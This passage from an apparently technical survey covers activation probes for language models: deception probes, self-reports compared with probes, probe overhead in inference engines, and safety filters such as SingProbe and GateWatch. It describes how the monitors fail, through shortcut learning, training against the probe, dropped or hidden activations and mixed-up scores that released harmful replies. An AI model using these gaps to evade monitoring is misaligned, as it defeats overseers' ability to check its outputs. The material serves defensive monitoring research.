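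Probes for deception have a similar weakness. Researchers often obtain lies by instructing a model to lie, so a probe can learn to detect the instruction instead of the lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested this with replies that stated nothing true or false, so that the correct label for lying was the same throughout. Probes could still tell the instructions apart. The paper recommends varying which symbol stands for which answer, so that a probe cannot rely on the symbol, and applying one fixed probe to every condition. A probe retrained for each condition may find a different signal each time, which could look like a change in the model.

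The wording around the training examples can matter more than the design of the probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance, much more than the training data, layer or pooling rule. The best single probe raised the AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. The larger gain is an upper limit because the researchers matched probes to types after seeing the results.

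The remedy is to test a probe on data where the likely shortcuts fail, and to retest it whenever the users, prompts or model change. Quantisation counts as a change to the model because it alters the hidden states. Phones and other small devices often run quantised versions of models that researchers probed at full precision, so probes need retesting there. Readings can also become unreliable if developers train a model against the probe.

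### Probes compared with self-reports

Asking the model takes less work than building a probe, but its answer also needs testing. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), Ferrara altered the internal computation of eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. Most alterations were to the residual stream at layer 16. In matched sham runs, Ferrara asked the same question without altering anything.

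The sham runs are essential because models tend to give the same answer every time. In one set of tests, Mistral-7B reported a change in 95% of the altered runs, but also in almost 90% of the sham runs. Qwen2.5-7B always answered that nothing had changed. In the largest experiment, with 11,216 pairs of runs on these two models, the AUROC of the reports was 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance level. A smaller test of all eight models also found no ability to tell altered runs from sham runs, and changing the layer or the kind of alteration made no difference.

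Linear probes at layer 16 correctly classified 46 of 48 held-out runs as altered or sham for Qwen, and 36 of 48 for Mistral. Ferrara retrained each probe 200 times on shuffled labels, and none of the retrained probes did as well. Probes at later layers, including the last layers before the model writes its answer, made no errors, so the information was still available when the model could have reported it.

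The comparison favours the probes because they learned from labelled examples and the models did not. When Ferrara fine-tuned a copy of Qwen on 400 altered and 400 sham runs, its reports were right in all 200 test runs, even though the alterations were new to it. So a model can learn to report this kind of event. Without such training, its answers to a direct question were uninformative here, while a small linear probe detected the change.

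In its untrained reports, Qwen always denied any change, but its confidence carried some information, averaging 0.62 in the altered runs and 0.86 in the sham runs. Used as a score to tell the two apart, this confidence had an AUROC of 0.647, far below what the probe's accuracy suggests.

Claude's report of the sport it had silently picked was more accurate than the reports from Ferrara's models, but Claude is a different model, and the sport was a familiar concept with a name. Ferrara's models had to detect a disturbance that corresponded to no particular word, which may be harder to report.

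## What a probe adds to each token: arithmetic, memory and data movement

A probe does very little arithmetic compared with the language model it reads, even if it has millions of weights. Most of its overhead comes from moving the hidden state to the probe and from interrupting the inference engine (the software that runs the model for its users).

### Counting the arithmetic

A MAC, or multiply-accumulate, is one multiplication and one addition. A linear probe on a hidden state with d entries needs d MACs, one for each weight. A language model also uses each weight about once per token, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 8 billion MACs per token. The table assumes such a model, hidden states of 4,096 entries, and weights stored in 16 bits.

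| | MACs per token | Share of the model's MACs | Stored weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 4,096 | 0.00005% | 8 KB |
| Network with 256 hidden units | 1.05 million | 0.013% | 2.1 MB |
| Probe with 10 million parameters | 10 million | 0.125% | 20 MB |
| Language model | 8 billion | 100% | 16 GB |

These figures are for one reading per token. Linear probes on all 32 layers of a model would need 131,072 MACs per token, still less than 0.002% of the model's own. A probe that reads only the last prompt token runs once per request.

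The count leaves out the part of attention that compares each new token with all earlier ones. In a 32-layer model of this width, that takes about 262,000 MACs per earlier token, or 2.6 billion after 10,000 tokens, so the probe's share falls as the text grows. Its share is larger in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

Most methods of reading hidden states take little arithmetic. The main exceptions are sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which are closely related. *Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) used a transcoder with 163,840 features to detect harmful replies from Qwen3-4B. That model's hidden states have 2,560 entries, so computing every feature would take about 419 million MACs, a tenth of what the model needs. The detection rules used only 15 features, which take 38,400 MACs to compute. Computing only the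 needed features works when each feature's value can be computed without the others. Some autoencoders keep only the few features with the largest values, so they must compute all of them to find which to keep.

### Why memory limits decoding

A processor has to fetch a weight from memory before it can multiply by it. During prefill, it can use each weight for hundreds or thousands of prompt tokens at once, so arithmetic limits the speed. During decode, a single request uses each weight only once per step, so the processor spends most of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory.

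Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *PreFT*, give a formula for the number of arithmetic operations per byte moved. They apply it to small add-ons that adapt a model to one user, but it also fits the first layer of a probe. For a matrix with d inputs and r outputs, applied to b tokens at once, the intensity is

I = 2bdr / (2(bd + dr + br)) = 1 / (1/r + 1/b + 1/d)

The ratio of operations to bytes counts two operations per multiply-accumulate (MAC) and two bytes for every number in the inputs, weights and outputs. An H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, needs about 295 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy.

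A linear probe has r = 1, so its intensity stays below 1 however many requests share the batch. With 32 requests, a probe with 256 hidden units reaches about 28, and a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix in the model reaches about 32. All of these are far below 295, so the number of bytes moved is a better guide to decoding time than the number of MACs.

For a single request, the probe's share of the weight bytes equals its share of the MACs if the probe and the model store their weights with the same number of bits. Quantising only the model raises the probe's share of the bytes. Storing the 8-billion-parameter model in 4 bits shrinks it from 16 GB to 4 GB. A 10-million-parameter probe left in 32 bits takes 40 MB, which is 1% of the model's size and eight times the probe's share of the arithmetic. A linear probe's share of the bytes remains negligible.

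Requests in a batch that use the same probe can share one read of its weights. If 32 requests each use their own 10-million-parameter probe, every step reads 640 MB of probe weights, or 4% of the size of the 16-bit model. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues avoided the same problem with per-user add-ons by applying them only during prefill. A probe on the last prompt token avoids it too, because it also runs only during prefill.

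### Stored weights and per-request state

On a server, a probe's weights take memory from the key-value cache, whose size limits how many requests the server can handle at once. Llama-3.1-8B needs about 128 KB of cache per token, so a 20 MB probe takes the space of about 150 tokens.

Sparse autoencoders take much more memory. In *OrigaMI*, Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) ran five of them on a 70-billion-parameter model spread over four GPUs, and the autoencoders took up 11.5 GB on each GPU. Removing them from memory let the cache grow from 20,000 to 30,000 blocks, so the server could handle about 50 requests at once instead of 35.

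A probe also stores some values for each request, and the memory they take depends mainly on the pooling rule. A running mean of scores needs only a sum and a count, about 8 bytes. Attention pooling needs its two running sums and usually the highest attention score so far, which keeps the exponentials from overflowing. The harmful-reply probe of Chrabąszcz and colleagues stores the highest value of each of 256 entries at up to 14 layers, which takes up to about 14 KB at 32 bits per value. None of these memory requirements grow with the length of the reply.

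Storing the hidden states themselves takes more memory. LiLaVe, the verifier that scores hidden states from five layers at the last 16 tokens, would need about 650 KB per request to hold them for Llama 3.1 8B. It could instead score each state as it arrives and keep the latest 80 scores, but it would then have to score every token, and most of them won't be among the last 16.

### Continuous batching and the matching problem

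Servers use continuous batching, in which the engine assembles a new batch of requests before every step. Between steps, it admits new requests and removes finished ones, and it may split a long prompt into chunks that it processes alongside other requests' decoding (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *CORUN*). Each layer receives all the batch's tokens as rows of one table that doesn't record which request each row belongs to.

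Suppose request A has reached its 21st generated token, request B is processing four prompt tokens, and request C is decoding one token. The table has one row per token, so A has row 0, B has rows 1 to 4, and C has row 5. If A then finishes, B may move to row 0. A probe that kept its running score by row number would then add the scores for B's tokens to A's score.

Khatri's Undercurrent library works out the owner of each row from the scheduler's list of requests. For each request, the list gives the number of tokens already computed, c, and the number scheduled for this step, n. The library goes through the list and keeps a running total, the offset, of the rows already assigned. Counting from zero, the request's token number k in this step has

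row = offset + k, and position in the text = c + k

For request A, c is 120 and n is 1, so the token is in row 0 at position 120. The prompt fills positions 0 to 99, so this is the 21st generated token. The calculation takes little compute, but the library has to repeat it at every step. All layers in a step can share the result.

A probe can miss harmful replies if the server mixes up scores from different requests. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues store each score under its request's identifier and start each new request from an empty state. When they removed both safeguards from their harmful-reply filter, the server released 878 replies that the same rules would otherwise have blocked.

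Prefix caching, another way to reduce computation, can also remove the activations a probe needs. If several prompts begin with the same text, the engine reuses the stored keys and values for that text and skips those tokens. *ProbeX*, an open-source project that tests safety probes on live servers, found that a probe on the last prompt token still worked because the engine always recomputes that token. When many prompts shared a beginning, probes that read tokens inside the prompt could not read 94.4% of them. Forcing the engine to recompute these tokens restored the readings but cut throughput by a factor of about 2.2.

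### Launches, CUDA graphs and copies

A GPU runs a model as a long series of small programs called kernels, which the CPU normally launches one at a time. *Foundry* (2026) explains that decoding uses many short kernels, so launching them individually can take a significant part of the total time.

Kernel launch time matters even more for probes because their kernels are small. On a GPU that reads 2 terabytes per second, the 16 GB model takes 8 milliseconds to read and the linear probe's weights take 4 nanoseconds. A 5-microsecond kernel launch would take over a thousand times as long as reading the probe's weights. A probe may also need several kernels, for example to copy the hidden state, compute the weighted sum and compare the result with a threshold.

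CUDA graphs, a feature of Nvidia's GPU software, remove most of the kernel launch overhead. The engine runs the model once while the software records every kernel, its order and the memory addresses it uses. The engine can then replay the whole recording with one launch. Each recording has a fixed batch size, so engines make recordings for a range of sizes and pad smaller batches to fit. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a batch of 31 tokens uses a recording for 32, with one dummy token. Engines commonly use graphs only for decode, because prompts vary too much in length.

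A replay repeats only the recorded GPU work and runs no Python. It therefore skips forward hooks, the Python functions that run whenever a layer finishes and are the usual way to read a hidden state. To use hooks, an operator has to turn the graphs off and launch kernels individually, which is called eager mode. In ProbeX's tests with a single request, eager mode nearly tripled vLLM's time per token, while copying the hidden state inside the graph added almost no time.

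If the probe runs on the CPU, the engine must also copy the hidden state there. One hidden state takes 8 KB, and a full set from 32 layers takes 262 KB per token, or 262 MB for a 1,000-token prompt. The engine has to wait for a synchronous copy to finish, but it can keep running during an asynchronous one.

Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, measured how much each source adds to the overhead. Their library, DMI-Lib, copies hidden states into a reserved buffer on the GPU, and a background thread moves them to the CPU. On Qwen3-1.7B, this slowed a decoding step by 5%. A version that used Python hooks instead of the GPU buffer slowed it by 64%. Disrupting the model's optimised execution caused about 95% of the hook-based version's slowdown, and moving data caused the rest.

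An asynchronous copy can't exceed the capacity of the connection between GPU and CPU. If the model produces hidden states faster than the connection can carry them, the buffer eventually fills up, however large it is, and the engine has to slow down or discard some of them. Running the probe on the GPU avoids this problem because only the score has to be copied to the CPU. Blum and colleagues copy a few bytes per request between steps, when the engine already exchanges information with the CPU.

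Some values that a probe might read never reach the GPU's main memory. ReProbe's attention version uses the attention weights from each token to the five before it, but the fast attention kernels in most inference engines compute these weights in small blocks and discard them. Blum and colleagues wrote a modified kernel that keeps the largest weights. The residual stream is easier to read because the layers already write it to memory. Yu and colleagues found that copying it left the output of a small Qwen3 model bit-for-bit identical, but copying the queries and keys inside attention changed the rounding slightly when the model ran in a 16-bit format.

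### Undercurrent's inline and asynchronous probes

In Undercurrent, released in November 2026, users list extraction points in a short configuration file. Each point specifies a probe, the layers and token positions it reads, and whether it runs inline or asynchronously. For example, one point could check the last prompt token at layer 16 inline, while another reads every second generated token at three layers without delaying the reply.

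An inline probe stops the model until it has finished. Khatri estimates the time it adds to a decoding step as

added time ≈ Σ m · (t_c + t_p)

The sum runs over the inline extraction points. For each point, m is the number of hidden states it reads in that step, t_c is the time to copy one of them to the probe, and t_p is the time the probe takes to process it. If copying takes 20 microseconds per hidden state, a probe that reads one layer and takes 30 microseconds to process it adds 50 microseconds to every token. A probe that reads three layers and takes 100 microseconds to process each adds 360, for a total of 410. The formula doesn't include the language model's size, so the same probes slow a fast model by a larger percentage than a slow one.

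An operator can limit how long the system waits for the probe, for example to 250 milliseconds. If the probe takes longer or crashes, the system either continues the reply or stops it. Khatri recommends continuing for quality monitors, and stopping where unchecked output would be worse than an incomplete reply. After five failures in a row, the library removes the time limit and returns to its default of waiting until the probe finishes. This avoids repeated timeouts, but could make each wait longer if the probe is merely slow.

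An asynchronous probe has a queue for each request, which holds up to 32 hidden states by default. The model adds hidden states to the queue and continues generating, while a separate thread passes them to the probe in order. If the queue is full, the library can discard the oldest entry, discard the new one, or make the model wait. When the reply ends, the probe processes the remaining entries before returning its result.

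Khatri tested these three rules with a queue of four and a deliberately slow probe, which took 100 milliseconds per hidden state, about twice as long as a decoding step. The model was the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, running on a laptop's CPU. It generated 64 tokens for each of 16 prompts, which gave 1,008 hidden states for the probe to process.

| Rule for a full queue | Hidden states processed | Time to last token | Time including verdict |
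|---|---|---|---|
| No probe | – | 2.96 s | 2.96 s |
| Discard the oldest | 479 | 2.67 s | 3.11 s |
| Discard the newest | 503 | 2.69 s | 3.11 s |
| Make the model wait | 1,008 | 5.96 s | 6.44 s |

Discarding hidden states kept the model at full speed, but the probe missed about half of them, so it could easily have missed a signal that appears at only one token. Discarding the oldest entries keeps more of the later text, while discarding new ones keeps more of the earlier text. Making the model wait preserved every hidden state but halved the model's speed.

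### What eight probes cost on a laptop

Khatri also tested faster probes on the same laptop. The slowest of these were small networks with 768 inputs, 256 hidden units and one output. Their weights were random, which doesn't affect their speed. Running eight of them inline on every generated token took 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of a decoding step of about 47 milliseconds.

The cost model predicts about half the measured overhead. Each probe network needs 196,864 MACs, so eight need about 1.57 million, or 1.3% of GPT-2's 124 million. At the rate the laptop ran GPT-2, one probe network should have taken about 75 microseconds, but it took 160.

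The simplest probe in the tests computed only the length of the hidden state vector. This takes 768 MACs, which would last about 0.3 microseconds at GPT-2's speed, but the probe took 24 microseconds. Nearly all of that must be the overhead of calling a probe from Python and returning a number. This overhead is almost the same for larger probes, so it probably explains some of the extra time they took. Combining eight probes into one call should therefore save more time than making each of them smaller.

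The probes' cost was not visible in the overall speed. Generation with probes was between 3.7% slower and 6.4% faster than without them, and the speed without probes varied by about 5% between repeats. Several set-ups appeared faster with probes, possibly because the test without them ran first. Khatri therefore gives no figure for the overall slowdown. The 2.7% figure comes from timing the probes directly, which is more reliable here.

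Running the same eight networks asynchronously moved their work to other processor cores but didn't reduce it. They took 2.0 seconds of probe time per repeat, or about 250 microseconds per hidden state, compared with 160 inline. Competition between threads might explain the difference. A laptop with idle cores can do this work without delaying the reply, but it still uses energy.

Khatri doesn't report overhead on GPUs, and the laptop results don't substitute for GPU measurements. Decoding steps are much shorter on a GPU, so the same fixed overhead would take up a larger share of each one. Undercurrent's support for vLLM, a widely used server engine, is still experimental. It uses Python hooks, which require eager mode, and copies every hidden state it reads to the CPU in 32 bits. If one request's probe makes the engine wait, it delays every request in the batch. When a probe triggers a stop,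 the reply ends at the next step at the earliest, and by then the model has usually produced at least one more token.

The library also must correct for how vLLM stores the residual stream. In Llama-type models, vLLM delays the last addition in each layer, leaving two parts for the next layer to add. A simple hook would take only the first part, the MLP's output, and give the probe a vector quite unlike the ones it was trained on. Undercurrent adds the two parts before giving the probe the result. In a test on two tiny models, its readings from vLLM matched those from the standard Hugging Face software to within 0.1%.

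### Capturing hidden states inside a CUDA graph

IBM's vLLM Hook reads hidden states while keeping the graphs switched on. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, describe how the plug-in makes the capture part of the recording:

1. It reserves a fixed area of GPU memory for each layer it may read.
2. It adds the copy into that area to the GPU work that the engine records. Every replay then repeats the copy, with no need for Python.
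3. Before each step, a wrapper around the engine's input preparation notes which requests are in the batch and which layers each of them needs.
4. After the step, a wrapper around the model's execution collects the hidden states and assigns them to their requests.

Fixed memory areas suit the graph because a recording always writes to the same addresses. Because these areas are reused, the plug-in has to collect each step's hidden states before the next step overwrites them. The probe runs in a separate component, called an analyzer, after the model has finished, so this design suits observation better than stopping a reply partway through.

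Ko and colleagues say that capture adds little overhead to decoding, but they give no figure. The design should be much faster than the plug-in's earlier version, which used synchronous copies and prevented graph replay. Yu and colleagues found that when the earlier version exported every layer, each token took five to eight times as long as without the plug-in. Since version 0.18, vLLM has also had its own system for extracting hidden states, described in Schmitt-Ulms's *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*. According to the project page for IBM's *vLLM.hook*, that system requires an extra draft model, which leaves less memory for the key-value cache.

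Zhang and colleagues also make the decision on the GPU, so their inline probe doesn't have to wait for a copy to the CPU. A kernel updates each request's score before the model chooses its next token. If the score means the reply should end, the kernel forces the end-of-text token. The CPU only records what happened, after the next step has begun. Their copy operation also writes the current step number, which lets the same kernel check whether the capture ran. If the number is out of date, the server sends the user a fixed refusal, so that a failed capture isn't mistaken for a harmless reading.

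The drawback is that the operator has to decide what to record before the server starts. Adding a layer normally requires a new recording, and Blum and colleagues measured a 28-second restart for Llama-3.1-8B, most of it spent recording the graphs. Their system includes all the probes from the start and switches off individual kernels in the recording when they aren't needed. Switching a kernel off takes microseconds, and inactive probes add no measurable time.

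### Whether probe time disappears behind the model's

Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, make a stronger claim about latency. They argue that a probe runs at the same time as the model, so the user waits only for the slower of the two:

L = max(T_llm, T_probe)

Their own probe reads the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B at the last prompt token and predicts whether the prompt is harmful. It ran in under 1 millisecond, compared with 50 to 500 milliseconds for generation, and they call it effectively free. They give its size as 12.6 million parameters, but the six layers they list add up to 13.9 million; both figures are less than 0.2% of the model's size. With external text filters, the total time is the sum of the times for the prompt filter, the model, the response filter and the network.

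The formula assumes that the probe and the model start together, but this probe can't start until the prompt has passed through the last layer. Suppose prefill takes 20 milliseconds, decoding takes 180 and the probe takes 1. If the probe runs alongside decoding, it finishes after 21 milliseconds and the reply finishes after 200, which matches the formula. If the system waits for the probe's result before it starts decoding, the reply takes 201 milliseconds, a difference that hardly matters for a single check.

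It matters more when a probe must approve every token before the model continues. With 100 tokens and 1 millisecond per check, Khatri's additive formula for inline probes gives a total of 300 milliseconds, while the maximum formula still gives 200.

Undercurrent's slow-probe test checks the maximum formula. For each reply, the probe had 63 hidden states to read at 100 milliseconds each, or 6.3 seconds of work, and the model took 2.96 seconds on its own. The total would be about 9.3 seconds if the two times added up, and 6.3 seconds under the maximum formula. The measured total was 6.44 seconds when the model waited for space in the queue and no data was lost, so the maximum is a good approximation for an asynchronous probe.

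For inline probes, the overall timings are too noisy to confirm or rule out the additive formula. It predicts that the eight small networks add 82 milliseconds to a reply of about 3 seconds. The measured difference was 170 milliseconds, but random variation was about as large. The support for the formula comes from how the software works. It pauses the model while an inline probe runs, so the probe's running time is added to the model's.

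Khatri and colleagues also list early termination, in which the probe stops a harmful reply immediately, among the advantages of their approach. This is difficult to combine with zero delay. While an asynchronous probe examines one token, the model may already be producing the next, and a streaming server may have sent the first one to the user. The server could hold back each token until the probe has checked it. If the probe is faster than a decoding step, each token would then reach the user slightly late, but the delays wouldn't accumulate. Zhang and colleagues hold back the whole reply until the model has finished, so they can withdraw all of it, but the user can't read it as the model writes it.

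Overlapping the probe with the model saves time only if the hardware has spare capacity. On a fully loaded GPU, the probe takes memory bandwidth that the model could have used, which slows other requests even though none of them is waiting for the probe. On a single-core processor, the probe and the model must take turns, so their times add up even if the software calls the probe asynchronously.

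## Overhead measured on data-centre GPUs

A probe can score every token of a reply on a busy server while slowing generation by less than half a percent. Ant Group measured this with SingProbe, the open-source safety filter it describes in the *SingProbe Technical Report*. Less efficient designs can reduce a server's throughput by a third when running 1,000 probes at once.

### SingProbe: a score for every token

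SingProbe reads one shallow, one middle and one deep layer of the model and joins their hidden states into a single vector per token. A small attention block combines this vector with those of earlier tokens, and a linear layer turns the result into ten scores. Eight describe the user's intent (seven kinds of risk, plus "safe"). The other two estimate whether the reply so far is unsafe and whether it contains made-up facts. An attention block like this normally stores a key and a value for every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the length of the text, unlike that of simpler pooling rules.

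The probe for Ling-3.0-flash, a model with 124 billion parameters, has 5.2 million parameters. A probe's size depends on the width of the model's hidden states rather than on the model's total size, so the probes for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-397B both have 8.1 million parameters. Probes for small models are therefore larger as a share of the model. The one for Qwen3-0.6B has 2.2 million parameters, or 0.37% of the model's size.

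The training labels describe whole replies, but the probe has to score single tokens. An unsafe reply may begin with several harmless sentences, and a probe trained to call every token in it unsafe would learn to flag harmless openings. One remedy is to have a model write several continuations from each point and count how many turn out unsafe, which takes a lot of computation. Ant Group instead weights the tokens by the probe's own current scores:

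loss = Σ a_t · CE_t, where a_t = exp(β p_t / T) / Σ_j exp(β p_j / T)

Here CE_t is the cross-entropy penalty at token t, measured against the label of the whole reply, and p_t is the probability of harm the probe currently gives that token. The constant T sets how strongly the weights favour high scores. The factor β is the standard deviation of the scores divided by another constant, capped at 1. Early in training the scores are similar and their differences are mostly noise, so β is close to 0 and every token counts equally. As the scores spread out, β rises and high-scoring tokens count for more.

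Suppose T is 0.2, β is 1, and a reply has four tokens with scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The last token then gets 94% of the weight. If the reply's label is "unsafe", training mainly raises that token's score and has little effect on the harmless opening. If the label is "safe", the high score is a false alarm, and training mainly lowers it. The loss for hallucinations works the same way.

To test the loss, the team trained several probes on the same data and model, changing only the training method. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall, and token-level AUROC, which shows how well a probe locates the unsafe part of a reply. Averaged over eight datasets, F1 was 0.873 with the new loss, 0.854 with equal weights, and 0.865 with a reproduction of Anthropic's method, which weights tokens by their scores from the start of training. Token-level AUROC was 0.948 for both score-weighted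 methods and 0.923 for equal weights, so introducing the weights gradually, as the new loss does, made almost no difference to locating unsafe text. The best separate guard models scored 0.860 on F1 and 0.899 on token-level AUROC.

Scoring every token may also give some advance warning of unsafe output. The team took 500 partial replies that contained nothing unsafe so far, recorded the probe's score at the last token of each, and had the model write eight continuations per reply. About 2% of continuations were unsafe in the lowest-scoring group and 43% in the highest. Some of this difference may come from the questions, since a harmful question makes both a high score and an unsafe continuation more likely.

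### SingProbe under load

Ant Group tested the probe on Ling-3.0-flash with prompts of 8,192 tokens, replies of 1,024 tokens, and 1 to 32 simultaneous requests. In each of eight rounds, the team compared median times with and without the probe. The table shows the added time when the probe ran during both prefill and decode, with the standard deviation across rounds.

| Requests at once | Time between tokens | Time to first token |
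|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.18% ± 0.15 | +0.89% ± 0.29 |
| 2 | +0.33% ± 0.12 | +2.25% ± 4.86 |
| 4 | +0.38% ± 0.10 | +1.85% ± 7.77 |
| 8 | +0.21% ± 0.12 | +1.01% ± 0.53 |
| 16 | +0.39% ± 0.12 | +0.86% ± 1.15 |
| 32 | +0.47% ± 0.15 | +1.34% ± 0.37 |

The measurements of time between tokens are fairly stable, but several measurements of time to first token are mostly noise. When the probe ran only during decode, it did nothing before the first token, yet the measured time to first token still changed by −1.9% to +1.1%. In the more reliable results, for 1, 8 and 32 requests, probing increased the time to first token by about 1%.

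The *SingProbe Technical Report* concludes that the relative overhead does not grow with the number of requests, although the overhead in time between tokens shows a possible small increase, from 0.18% with one request to 0.47% with 32. The report gives percentages rather than times and doesn't name the GPU, so the overhead on other hardware is hard to predict.

The probe has 0.004% as many parameters as the model. Even if the model used only 5% of its weights for each token, the probe would account for less than 0.1% of the arithmetic. Most of the measured slowdown therefore probably comes from launching the probe's operations and moving data to it. The team estimated a similar slowdown for a related probe on a medical model with 100 billion parameters, where scoring every token would add 0.06 seconds, or 0.16%, to an average reply time of 37.3 seconds.

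### Why SingProbe reads three layers

The team also trained versions that read one, two, three, five or eight layers. For safety, the number hardly mattered. The AUROC for unsafe replies was 0.965 with one layer and 0.968 with three, and the AUROC for the user's intent stayed within 0.002 across all versions. Hallucinations were harder to detect from a single layer:

| Layers read | AUROC for hallucinations |
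|---|---|
| 1 | 0.775 |
| 3 | 0.796 |
| 8 | 0.799 |

Going from one layer to three added 0.021, and the next five added only about 0.003. Each extra layer widens the probe's input, which adds weights and computation, so the team chose three. The single-layer version read the model's last layer, which is often not the best one for a probe, so some of the 0.021 gain may come from reading a better layer rather than more layers.

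Low overhead is only useful if the detector stays accurate on text the model writes itself. On six benchmarks with fixed replies, SingProbe detected hallucinations in Ling-3.0-flash with an average AUROC of 0.80. When the model wrote its own answers to seven other sets of questions, the average was 0.73. DRIFT, another detector that reads hidden states, fell further, from 0.80 to 0.65.

The two tests used different datasets and defined the target differently, so the fall can't be attributed to free generation alone. In the second test, another language model compared each answer with the correct one, and any wrong answer counted as a hallucination, including a mistake in arithmetic. The AUROC ranged from 0.86 on questions about a given passage to 0.49, no better than guessing, on a collection of hard reasoning tasks. On two sets of maths problems it was 0.77 and 0.79. The smaller Ling-3.0-tiny,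 with 7.9 billion parameters, averaged 0.68 across the seven datasets.

### GateWatch: short rules over sparse features

SingProbe computes its scores with millions of weights that nobody can interpret. Sparse autoencoder features are a more readable input, because many of them have a description such as "promotional offers". However, computing all the features takes a lot of computation and memory. For Gemma-2-9B, whose hidden states have 3,584 entries, an encoder with 16,384 features needs 59 million MACs per token and about 113 MiB of memory for every layer it reads.

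Spanioli and David (2026), in *GATEWATCH*, avoid most of this cost by computing only the features that a probe uses. Each of their probes is a Boolean circuit, a short rule made of AND, OR, NOT and XOR operations on yes-or-no inputs. They build a circuit in four steps:

1. They run labelled examples through the model and record, for every feature at each of the 42 layers, whether it fired at the last token, at any token, and at two or more tokens. A feature fires when its value exceeds a threshold. This gives about two million yes-or-no inputs.
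2. They rank the inputs by how much the firing rate differs between positive and negative examples, and keep those with the largest differences.
3. They build candidate circuits of at most five gates, either by searching through possible formulas, by training a network of gates, or by compressing a trained linear classifier with software for designing computer chips.
4. They choose the candidate that is most accurate on held-out examples.

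In a simplified example, a rule flags a message as spam if a feature for offers fires anywhere in the message and a feature for personal names or forms of address does not fire at the last token. The rule flags "Get your free prize", where "free" and "prize" both count as offers, but not "Thanks, John", which contains no offer and ends with a name.

When many probes run together, the server computes each feature once, however many circuits use it. It also looks up each circuit's output in a stored table instead of evaluating the gates one by one. A circuit with five two-input gates has at most six inputs, and so at most 2⁶ = 64 input combinations, whose outputs the server stores as a single 64-bit number.

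Spanioli and David tested the circuits on 24 text classification tasks, including spam, sentiment, grammar and the truth of answers. On average, the circuits from the search method were the most accurate and used 3.8 features and 3.5 gates. For each task, the best dense probe in the table is whichever of five types that read the raw hidden state did best on held-out data.

| Probe | What it reads | Average accuracy |
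|---|---|---|
| Best dense probe | Layer 20, last token | 83.8% |
| Linear probe | Layer 20, last token | 83.8% |
| Full SAE probe | Layer 20, last token | 81.7% |
| GateWatch | All layers, all tokens | 80.5% |
| GateWatch | All layers, last token | 78.5% |
| GateWatch | Layer 20, last token | 74.0% |

GateWatch was 1.2 points behind the full SAE probe, a gap that could be due to chance, as the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.6 points behind to 1.3 points ahead. But GateWatch needed access to every layer and token to get that close. With the same access as the SAE probe, it was 7.6 points behind. Spanioli and David did not measure the other probes' accuracy with access to every layer and token, so GateWatch's true disadvantage may be larger than the main comparison suggests.

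Most of the accuracy loss seems to come from using so few features, not from the Boolean rules. Linear probes, small networks and decision trees trained on the same few features were 80.4% to 80.6% accurate, almost the same as the circuits.

GateWatch beat the SAE probe by an average of 2.6 points on 13 tasks that depend mainly on which concepts a text contains, but trailed it by 5.6 points on 11 tasks that depend on how statements relate to each other. Deciding whether a reasoning step follows from the earlier ones is a task of the second kind, so these circuits are probably better at detecting a topic than an error in reasoning.

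A short rule is also only as clear as its features. One early circuit, which judged whether a sentence answered a question, used a feature described as "Phrases indicating social awareness or activism". Either the description is wrong, or the circuit picked up an accidental pattern in the training data. People can at least notice the problem by reading the rule, but Spanioli and David have not tested whether people understand these circuits better than a list of a linear probe's largest weights.

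### Probes compared with separate guard models

*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) compares probes with guard models, which are text monitors that check the prompt before the main model, here Llama-3.2-3B, answers. The probes read every prompt token at every layer. They combine the tokens within each layer into one vector, combine the layers' vectors into a single vector, and apply a linear classifier to the result.

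They tried three ways of combining vectors. The simplest takes the mean or maximum of each entry across the vectors. The second, a scoring gate, is a form of attention pooling that first uses the tanh function to limit each vector's score to between −1 and 1. The third uses full attention, in which the vectors first exchange information.

Because of that limit, no vector in the scoring gate can have more than e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of another, so a single token in a 500-token prompt can have at most 1.5% of the total weight. This may partly explain why the scoring gate was less accurate than full attention, which has no such limit.

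The speed test ran 2,000 prompts of up to 512 tokens through the model one at a time, generating a single token for each. Each guard model ran before the main model, so the total time is the sum of the two.

| Set-up | Added parameters | Time per prompt | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model alone | – | 26.4 ms | 6.5 GB |
| With pooling probe | 3,000 | 29.7 ms | 6.5 GB |
| With scoring probe | 100,000 | 30.9 ms | 6.7 GB |
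| With attention probe | 35 million | 40.3 ms | 7.0 GB |
| With ToxicChat-T5 | 780 million | 88.3 ms | 8.0 GB |
| With WildGuard | 7 billion | 100.3 ms | 21.1 GB |
| With Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 123.2 ms | 22.8 GB |

The probes added 3 to 14 milliseconds and at most about 0.5 GB of memory. The guard models added 62 to 97 milliseconds, and the two largest more than tripled memory use. Memory use tracked parameter count much more closely than time did. The smallest guard has a quarter as many parameters as the main model but took more than twice as long, and the pooling probe took 3.2 milliseconds with only 3,000 parameters. The pooling probe must spend nearly all of that time collecting and combining hidden states.

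The attention probe was about as accurate as the slower guard models. On ToxicChat, a set of real prompts to chatbots, it had an F1 of 84.5%, compared with 82.2% for ToxicChat-T5, which was also trained on that dataset. The pooling and scoring probes reached 73.5% and 80.5%. When Meyoyan and Del Corro instead trained the attention probe on WildGuard's data, its F1 on ToxicChat dropped to 72.9%, compared with 70.8% for WildGuard itself. On WildGuard's own test set, the probe scored 88.6% and WildGuard scored 88.9%.

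The attention probe could probably be smaller. Versions with 18 million to 283 million parameters all had F1 scores between 82.8% and 84.5% on ToxicChat, and the largest did not score highest.

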